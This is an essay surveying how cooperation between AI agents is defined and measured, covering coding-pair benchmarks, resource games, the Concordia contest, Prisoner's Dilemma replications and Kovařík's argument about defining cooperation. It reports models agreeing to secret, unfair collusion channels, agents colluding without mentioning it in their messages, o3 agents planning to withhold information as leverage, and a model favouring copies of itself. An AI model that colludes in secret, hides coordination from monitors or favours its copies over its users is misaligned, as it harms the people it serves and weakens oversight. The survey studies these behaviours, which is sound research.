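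The way an act is described can affect whether language models agree to it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a private channel to one other player in a game and told them that it was secret and unfair to the rest. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted every time and Qwen 58% of the time. The neutral description withheld a relevant fact, so the two models may not have been reacting only to the wording. Still, a model's refusal to "collude" is poor evidence that it will refuse the same arrangement under another name.

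If collusion were a distinct kind of behaviour, it might be detectable in the agents' internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on agents instructed to collude. In a card game where the messages revealed little, the best method for each of four models separated collusive from honest runs almost perfectly. The probes worked less consistently on agents that began colluding without instructions. In one of those settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading their messages would have helped even less.

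## How current tests decide that AI agents cooperated

The main tests of cooperation between AI agents score what the agents produce or do, not their internal activity. Each scoring rule is in effect a definition of cooperation, even when its designers don't present it as one, and the rules differ a good deal.

### Comparing a pair of agents with one agent

*CooperBench* counts a pair of coding agents as successful if their combined code works. Each of its 652 tasks gives the agents different features to add to the same program. In one task, one agent must keep an image editable after the program saves it, and the other must make a backup before the program overwrites a file. Both features change the same saving function. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can send each other messages. The evaluator then merges their changes, and the merged program must pass the tests for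 both features. The designers also give both features to a single agent, to see how much splitting the work lowers the success rate.

In January 2026, GPT-5 solved 48% of the coding tasks alone and 28% in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% alone and 26% in pairs. Messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on where each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines but failed the task because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

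Splitting any job in two might cause losses like these, so the researchers also tested human programmers. The version of *CooperBench* presented in October 2026 reports that human pairs solved nine in ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three in ten. Even when each agent could complete its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time, so coding difficulty doesn't explain the result.

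Newer models do better. The benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 in May. The site also describes a test of a team in which a leader and a member shared a task list and notes.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal agents | 51% |
| One agent with both features | 56% |
| Leader and member | 61% |

The gap between a pair and a single agent had shrunk from 20 percentage points to five. Part of the improvement may be because the newer pairs could also exchange code through git, a system programmers use to combine their changes. But git caused a new problem. In 32% of the pairs, both agents submitted identical code because they had copied each other's changes until only one of the two features was left.

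The leader's team did better than a single agent, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from cooperation. After the member finished, the leader typically spent about two minutes, half the total time, working alone to fit the member's code into its own. TeamBench, another benchmark, addresses this problem by removing one role at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.2 alone, 28.9 as a full team of planner, executor and verifier, and only 1.1 as a team without the verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 gained much less from teamwork, scoring 35.6 alone and 37.8 as a full team.

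Faulty tasks caused some of the failures on CooperBench. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be faulty, usually because the hidden tests required something that the task description left open or didn't mention. One description asked for the file formats JSON and CSV, but the tests also required YAML. On the other 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 59.1% in pairs, 66.3% alone and 74.4% with a leader.

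Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, lets agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software then enforces. Two agents using it with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 79.1% of the 469 tasks. The researchers excluded the same tasks for every system, but this helped Relic more than some of its rivals because Relic had passed 21 of the excluded tasks, while GPT-5.5 working alone had passed 51. In a fairer comparison, which used the same model throughout on 47 tasks, an ordinary pair passed 13, a single agent passed 26 and a pair using Relic passed 28.

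Small differences like the one between 26 and 28 mean little. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared several ways of coordinating agents, found no significant differences among them, and concluded that gaps of up to about 15 percentage points could be noise. Relic leads the single agent by four points, but it leads the ordinary pair by 32, which is much stronger evidence that the rules helped.

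Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that the agents had cooperated. In 23% of CooperBench's tasks, the designers' solutions to the two features don't conflict, so two agents could ignore each other and still pass. Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents often succeeded even though they didn't know of each other. A failing score doesn't show that agents didn't cooperate, either, because a pair that agreed on everything but left one broken import gets the same zero as a pair that never communicated. In 72% of the failures by GPT-5.5's ordinary pairs, the tests couldn't run, typically because the code didn't load.

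### Scoring the process

Yang and colleagues designed COOP² to look at how a group reaches its result. They define cooperation as the process by which agents communicate, plan, revise their plans and act to meet a task's constraints together over time. A constraint can concern timing (agents must act at the same moment), place (they must be in the right positions), participation (enough capable agents must take part) or dependency (agents must first have certain tools or materials).

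One of their two test environments is a game in which agents gather resources and make tools. Suppose a deposit of iron needs two agents, each with a stone pickaxe. If only one agent tries to mine it, the participation constraint fails. If two agents try but one has no pickaxe, dependency fails. If one of them is too far away, place fails, and if they mine one time step apart, timing fails. The team would get no iron and the same score in each case, but the record of constraints shows which one failed. A program can also check the agents' plans against the constraints before they act, and Yang and colleagues use this check to start a conversation between agents whose plans are likely to fail.

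They tested three models in teams of three and six. Some teams exchanged no messages, some had a leader who assigned the work, and some had the agents speak in turn before acting. All had limited real time, so talking left less time for mining. The table gives the averages for six agents running GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models. A shortfall of 0 means every attempt met the constraint.

| Communication | Team score | Shortfall on place | Shortfall on dependency |
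|---|---|---|---|
| None | 691 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Through a leader | 230 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Speaking in turn | 35 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The silent team had by far the highest score and the worst record on both constraints. Its agents made good plans independently and had more time to carry them out. If we judged cooperation by task success, this would be the most cooperative team, although its members never exchanged messages. Weaker models sometimes benefited from talking. A leader raised the average score of six GPT-5.4-mini agents from 87 to 142, though the results varied widely between runs.

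The constraint record also has a weakness, because it covers only what the agents attempt. A team that gathers nothing but wood, which needs no tools, will never break a dependency. This may partly explain why the agents that spoke in turn had a perfect record. Yang and colleagues observed that these agents tended to follow the first speaker and were slow to move on to new resources. The silent agents also got full credit whenever two of them happened to reach a deposit at the right moment. Because team members share one score, the test can't show whether an agent would still help if it had something to lose by helping.

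*CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of simulated robots, reports success and coordination separately. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on both, completing 84.8% of the tasks with a coordination score of 0.90. Both measures, averaged over all the models, fell as teams grew from two agents to four. The two measures agree in these results, but they can disagree, as the silent GPT-5.4 team shows.

### Unwilling or unable to help

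A team may also fail because its members won't help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this in a game where helping, like every other action, costs nothing. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public list shows who holds what. An agent can ask for pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. Only the agent that submits a task earns its revenue, but every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

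The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program following this policy completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, OpenAI's o3 17%, and GPT-4.1-mini 6%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so a low score should mean that agents didn't send what others needed. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a low score should mean that agents failed to ask for the right pieces or to submit their tasks. The table gives the results for five of the eight models, as percentages of the 204 tasks.

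| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did badly in the normal game because it was poor at asking and submitting. The o3 agents could do the work but also did badly because they held back information. In 39.3% of the private notes they wrote before acting, they planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one agent called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes contained no such plans. When the researchers paid agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to about 100.

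The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks, but when requests were automatic, it completed only 17%. Saving the agents the trouble of asking shouldn't have lowered their output, so the automation must have changed something else, perhaps by flooding each agent with requests. The 17% therefore doesn't measure only willingness to help.

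When the researchers spelled out the best policy, including the rule to send information on request, o3's output rose by 83%. Output rose by 99% for GPT-5-mini, which had also withheld information. The models may therefore have withheld some of the information because they misinterpreted what "cooperate" required in this game.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. They found no significant correlation between performance in the game and a general measure of capability, but eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. All eight date from 2025, so these scores don't measure how willing the latest models are to help.

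Under Turner's definition, none of this would count as cooperation or defection, because an agent gains nothing by withholding a piece. The definition based on better equilibria fits more easily. If each agent's payoff is its own revenue, universal sharing and universal withholding are both equilibria, and sharing is better for everyone. However, we can't use a test in which agents lose nothing by helping to predict what an agent will do when it would lose a lot. An agent that sends information only for the bonus also gets the same credit as one that sends it for the group's sake.

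### Deciding in advance which strategies cooperate

Agents whose interests partly conflict need a different kind of test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest in which agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages, played social dilemmas on a reality show and decided whether to join a strike. Entrants designed their agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners, so the agents had to find the mutual gains themselves.

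Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most of the players were copies of the agent under test, and the rest were background players supplied by the organisers. In visitor mode, the agent under test joined a group of mostly background players. Suppose five workers must decide whether to strike. In resident mode, four of them might be copies of the tested agent and the fifth a background player who keeps working. This would test whether the strike holds when one worker breaks it. In visitor mode, the tested agent might join four background players who are used to striking together. This would test whether it recognises their practice and goes along with it.

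To score these outcomes without deciding how much one worker's wages count against another's, the organisers divided the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones before the test began. An agent's score depends on the proportion of players who end up with jointly cooperative strategies. This avoids having to compare payoffs, the difficulty that makes Turner's weighted sum so hard to apply, but it assumes the distinction that the test is supposed to measure.

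In the strike example, the test's organisers class workers who strike as cooperating and those who turn up for work as defecting, though the boss might well call the strike collusion. An agent that talked the boss into raising wages without a strike would serve its fellow workers at least as well, but it isn't clear which class its strategy belongs to. The organisers based their classes on common patterns of human behaviour, and the results can be no better than those classes.

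Twenty-five teams each wrote code to guide the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Agents had particular trouble where they needed to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so these teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

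A small 2024 model's score is weak evidence about current agents. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) tested much more capable agents with partners they hadn't trained with. The agents achieved the best results so far in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Yokai. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, they did worse than specialised programs when paired with other learned strategies. The players in each of these games share one score, so the results show that the newest agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners who have the same goal, but not that they would keep a strike going together or bargain fairly.

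### The same average from different agents

Experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma commonly report how often a group chooses C, the cooperative move. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) show how much this figure can leave out. To test whether language models could stand in for people in social experiments, they used them to repeat a large experiment originally run with human players. In one version, 625 agents each had four neighbours on a grid and chose one move per round to play against all of them. The researchers labelled the moves only "green" and "brown" to make the agents less likely to recognise the game.

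With each neighbour, a player scored 7 if both chose C, 10 if it chose D and the neighbour chose C, and 0 if the neighbour chose D. This isn't strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player facing a defector loses nothing by choosing C. Players therefore have a reason to defect out of greed, but not out of fear of being exploited.

The researchers tried nine models and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average was closest to the human average. In both groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. On the grid, people chose C 37% of the time and the model's agents 29%. Individual cooperation rates varied more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents, so many more people than agents cooperated very often or hardly at all.

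The agents also followed different rules from people. A person's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on that person's own last move. The agents also responded to their neighbours, but often more sharply than people did. On the grid, after an agent had defected, its neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect to the one seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose their moves at random brought some of the results closer to the human ones, but the agents' rules still differed from people's.

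An agent isn't uncooperative just because it acts unlike people. But a cooperation rate can also hide differences in behavior when nobody is comparing agents with people. Suppose that in one group 40 players always choose C and 60 never do, while in another group each of 100 players chooses C 40% of the time. Both groups have a cooperation rate of 40%. A player in the first group would benefit from finding out who the cooperators are and dealing only with them, but this wouldn't help in the second group, where everyone is equally likely to choose C.

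### One transcript, five results

Suppose two coding agents are adding features to a calendar program. Agent A is adding repeating events, and agent B is adding reminders, which need A's list of upcoming dates. B asks A what format the list will be in, and A doesn't reply. A asks B which file it is working on, and B answers truthfully. A promises to leave that file alone but edits it anyway.

B then tests its reminders before A's list exists, and the test fails. When the list is ready, B finds A's edit, rewrites its own code to work with it, and tests again. This time the reminders work, and the merged program passes both sets of tests.

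| What the measure counts | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the merged program | *CooperBench* | The pair succeeded |
| Attempts that met every constraint | Yang and colleagues | One of two |
| Requests answered truthfully | Yadav and colleagues | A: none of one; B: one of one |
| Agents with a strategy classed as cooperative | Concordia contest | One or both, depending on the classes |
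| Cooperative moves | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Two of four |

The result in the fourth row depends on which strategy the designers classed as cooperative beforehand. Only B would qualify if they had chosen "keep out of your partner's files", but A would qualify too if they had chosen "get both features into the finished program". The last row requires similar decisions. B's answer and rewriting count as cooperative moves there, and A's silence and broken promise as uncooperative ones. Another observer might leave out the rewriting because B needed working code for its own developer.

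A developer looking for a partner for their own agent would surely prefer B to A, but couldn't base that choice on the success of the merged program, because both agents share the credit for it. The rate of cooperative moves doesn't help either if it is reported only for the pair, because two agents that each made cooperative moves half the time would get the same 50%.

If B had left a broken import in its final version, the merged program wouldn't have run. The pair would have failed by the first measure, but the results in the other four rows would have been the same. If instead the agents had never exchanged a message, but had happened to choose the same date format and finish in the right order, the merged program would have passed and every attempt would have met its constraints. Their rate of answering requests would have been undefined, because neither agent would have asked the other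 for anything.

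## Whether a single definition should be expected

Five measures gave five different results for the same two coding agents. Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-wrote the work on simulating other players, argued in 2023 that we shouldn't count on a better definition one day replacing all five.

In Kovařík's account, people developed norms, practices and tricks that helped them deal with one another in many kinds of situation. Somebody once called one of these practices "cooperation". Others applied the word to practices that seemed similar, then to practices similar to those, until it covered a large and irregular cluster of behaviours and situations. Chance played a part in these extensions, so the concept's boundary is partly accidental. A formula that matched the boundary everywhere would have to be complicated enough to reproduce the accidents, so any short formula will probably fail somewhere.

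In the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" because it helps the other prisoner, but a police officer would say that the prisoner who confesses is cooperating. Both uses are ordinary English. Kovařík imagines a similar split in the word "fairness". One person extends the word from football to business, another extends it from family life to business, and business then has two concepts of fairness with the same name.

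Kovařík made up this history of the word and has low confidence in the argument. It isn't meant to cover every word. The word "lightning", for example, labels something that existed before anyone named it. Kovařík thinks what we call cooperation depends much more on how people happen to use the word.

### Trouble with joint welfare

Kovařík gives three cases that challenge the idea that cooperation means maximising joint welfare. In one, two agents each act optimally but never interact, perhaps because they live on separate islands. Their joint welfare is as high as it can be, but few people would say they were cooperating.

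Even if the definition also requires the agents to interact, it might count a rich person who is forced to give money to the poor as cooperating. If each person's payoff is the natural logarithm of their wealth, taking 100 from someone who has 1,000 and giving it to someone who has 10 lowers the first payoff by about 0.11 and raises the second by about 2.40. Kovařík says we could call this altruistic, but probably not cooperative.

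We could also require everyone to take part willingly. Members of a mafia may do so, and they seem to cooperate with one another, but they make society as a whole worse off. If joint welfare includes everyone's welfare, the definition excludes the mafia. If it includes only the members' welfare, the mafia qualifies, but then someone has to decide in each case whose welfare counts, as with the two sellers and their buyers.

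Each repair makes the definition longer, as Kovařík's argument predicts, but the failure of one definition doesn't show that every short definition must fail. Kovařík also points out that researchers have long disagreed on a definition. The 1996 panel expected several definitions to emerge rather than one.

### Replies to the argument

One commenter on Kovařík's post said it is hard to prove that a concept has no exact definition, just as it is hard to prove that no short program can compute a given object. Kovařík answered that if we knew the length of the shortest accurate description of cooperation, we could reject any much shorter attempt. Since we don't know it, Kovařík claims only that the concept seems complicated, so we shouldn't be too surprised if exact definitions fail. The commenter agreed that there is sometimes good evidence that no short description exists. For instance, a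 record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly takes about 1,000 bits to write down, but nobody has comparable evidence about cooperation.

The same commenter thought that some short definitions of cooperation, such as playing Pareto-better equilibria, are precise and useful even though they conflict with other sensible definitions. Mathematicians accept two conflicting tests for comparing the sizes of sets, and don't expect to discover which is the true one. By one test, a set is larger than another if it contains everything in the other set and more, so there are more whole numbers than even numbers. By the other test, two sets are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers are then the same size, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on.

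Kovařík agreed, but the comparison makes the problem look simpler than it is. The two tests conflict only when the sets are infinite, so mathematicians know where to be careful. Definitions of cooperation conflict even in the simplest games. For example, Turner's definition and the one based on better equilibria disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt.

Another commenter thought that researchers should look for a precise concept that is close to the vague one and serves its purpose better, rather than try to define the vague one. Mathematicians once used the words "function" and "polyhedron" loosely and ran into difficulties. They then found new concepts that served them better, rather than discovering what the words had really meant. Kovařík accepted this and added that the new concepts may leave out something important in the old one, which is fine as long as nobody forgets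 the difference. A third commenter warned that precise concepts tend to oversimplify minds and societies, sometimes with catastrophic results.

### Carnap's method of explication

Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the process begins with examples and informal explanations that identify which use of the old concept matters and for what purpose. Carnap then judges a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be exact, which usually means stating it in a clear system such as probability theory. It should be similar enough to the old concept to preserve the intended uses. It should be fruitful, for example by helping scientists state general laws. If several candidates do equally well on the first three criteria, Carnap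 prefers the simplest.

These criteria can conflict. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them, giving up some similarity to the everyday concept for a narrower one that was more fruitful for research.

Carnap's method also allows several replacements for one concept. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they can mean that *H* is likely given the evidence, so that *P*(*H*|*E*) is above some threshold, or that the evidence has made *H* more likely than before, so that *P*(*H*|*E*) > *P*(*H*). For example, a medical test might raise the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. If the threshold is 50%, the result confirms the disease in the second sense but not in the first. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms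 every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two senses, since some of the assumptions concern one and some the other.

Mixing two concepts of cooperation causes similar trouble. Cooperation seems to require passing up a chance to gain at the group's expense. Two stag hunters who trust each other also seem to be cooperating, even though neither has such a chance. The contradiction disappears if we use separate names for restraint, as in Turner's definition, and for reaching a better equilibrium.

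The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise because ordinary language is imprecise, and disappear once someone states them more exactly. That is a good answer in the case of the stag hunters, but it is less convincing when the audience expects the ordinary meaning. Suppose a company advertises its agents as "cooperative" and means only that they are compatible in the sense of Loftin and colleagues. Two agents that always defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet that standard, and customers would have good reason to complain that the company had changed the subject.

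### Using a definition outside its setting

Kovařík recommends defining cooperation for one setting, then checking how far the definition extends before it stops capturing what we meant. A formula can mislead because it often still gives an answer in settings where it no longer fits. Kovařík gives the example of Nash equilibrium, saying that some game theorists are so used to it that they believe it would be smart to defect against an identical copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

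The concept assumes that one player can switch while the other doesn't. That assumption suits players who decide independently but may not suit copies that always make the same choice.

Philosophers still disagree about such cases, as they do about Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that formal work has clarified the assumptions on each side, but that both views still have committed supporters. The example shows that the game theorists are relying on an assumption about independence that they might not notice, but given this disagreement, it doesn't prove them wrong.

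*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption adjustable. In its equilibrium concept for symmetric games, a player who considers changing strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, the concept is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, as for exact copies, the players must choose the strategy that is best when everyone uses it.

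Suppose both players always choose C in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one considers choosing D 1% of the time. That player would gain about 0.02 from exploiting the other, but would also expect the other to choose D *b*% of the time, at a loss of about 0.03*b*. If *b* is at least 2/3, the player expects no net gain from the change, so mutual C is an equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who regards the similarity as a mere correlation would still defect, however high *b* is.

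This concept can also mislead, because the similarity score may not measure what it is supposed to. The researchers told nine language models how similar they were to their opponents. Six of the models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. In a later test, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an opponent will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score. An opponent could exploit such models by arranging for them to receive a high score.

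### What regulators can do

A regulator may be able to avoid the word "cooperation". Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, recommends avoiding "artificial intelligence" because existing definitions don't meet the most important requirements for a legal definition. Schuett proposes that policymakers instead identify the risks they want to reduce and define the main sources of those risks. These could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

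The same approach could work for pricing algorithms. As Sethi suggests, a law could ban a specific feature, such as punishing a competitor's price cuts, instead of forbidding the algorithms to "cooperate" or "collude". But a ban on such punishment would not cover the seller in Hartline's example, who punishes nobody.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a definition can fail. It can be so loose that nobody knows what it covers, or so specific that it misses cases it should cover and covers cases it shouldn't. A law that bans "harmful cooperation" risks the first failure, and a law that lists forbidden program features risks the second. A legislature could reduce both risks by listing the features and stating the harm it wants to prevent, so that a regulator can update the list.

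Companies may also try to benefit from a vague term. Someone discussing Kovařík's post asked whether people could claim that nobody can deny they are cooperating, because cooperation is a fuzzy concept. Kovařík would dismiss this as a language game and treat them as uncooperative. A concept with a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Kovařík also suggested, without much confidence, that it might help to settle AI terminology before anyone has an interest in keeping it ambiguous.

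### What developers can do

Developers who test or train agents can't avoid the concept so easily, because they need something to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. It advises developers to state which definition they are using and what it leaves out, and to measure the parts of a composite concept separately. For the two agents working on the calendar program, developers would report separately whether the code worked, whether each agent answered its partner's requests and whether each agent kept its promises.

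*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* follows part of this advice. It restricts the Concordia contest's measure to "cooperation-eliciting" settings, in which an agent does well if and only if it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. A high score is therefore evidence of how an agent behaves in such settings, but not of how it behaves when helping others would leave it worse off.

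Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend separating two questions that developers often mix up. The first is whether the chosen definition captures what people care about, which users and policymakers can help answer without knowing machine learning. The second is whether the test measures what the definition describes. A test that is good enough in one context may not be in another, so Wallach and colleagues want developers to check it again whenever they use it for a new purpose.

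Training requires a further choice, because agents can be equally cooperative for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested this in a simulated economy where models earn credits by completing tasks. Each model must pay 10 credits per round for upkeep, and a model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The tested model chooses among ways to divide credits or pleasant tasks between itself and another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model, whether future partners would learn of the choice, and whether the tested model had been told it was in a repeated test scored by its average credits.

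| Condition | GPT Sol 5.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices stay private | Generous mainly to models described as close to itself or sharing its goals | Generous to nearly every model |
| Future partners learn of choices | More generous with credits and tasks | Little change |
| Repeated test scored by average credits | Much less generous | Favours credits for its own copies |

Perrault and Wilder infer that GPT cared about models it saw as very close to itself, and otherwise helped mainly when it expected something in return or shared the other model's goals. Fable's generosity mostly didn't depend on such benefits. An observer who saw only how each model privately divided credits with a copy of itself would have missed this difference, because both valued the copy's credits as much as their own.

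The word used for the copy also mattered. GPT often accepted its own shutdown so that a "continuation" of itself could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models respond strongly to such framing, so these results may not predict what the same models would do elsewhere.

An agent's reasons for cooperating matter most when circumstances change. An agent that helps its copy because it cares about the copy should keep helping when their rewards conflict, whereas one that helps because they share a goal should stop. A company that runs copies of one agent for competing customers would probably prefer the second kind, because in a negotiation between two customers, an agent that cared about its copy might give away its customer's money.
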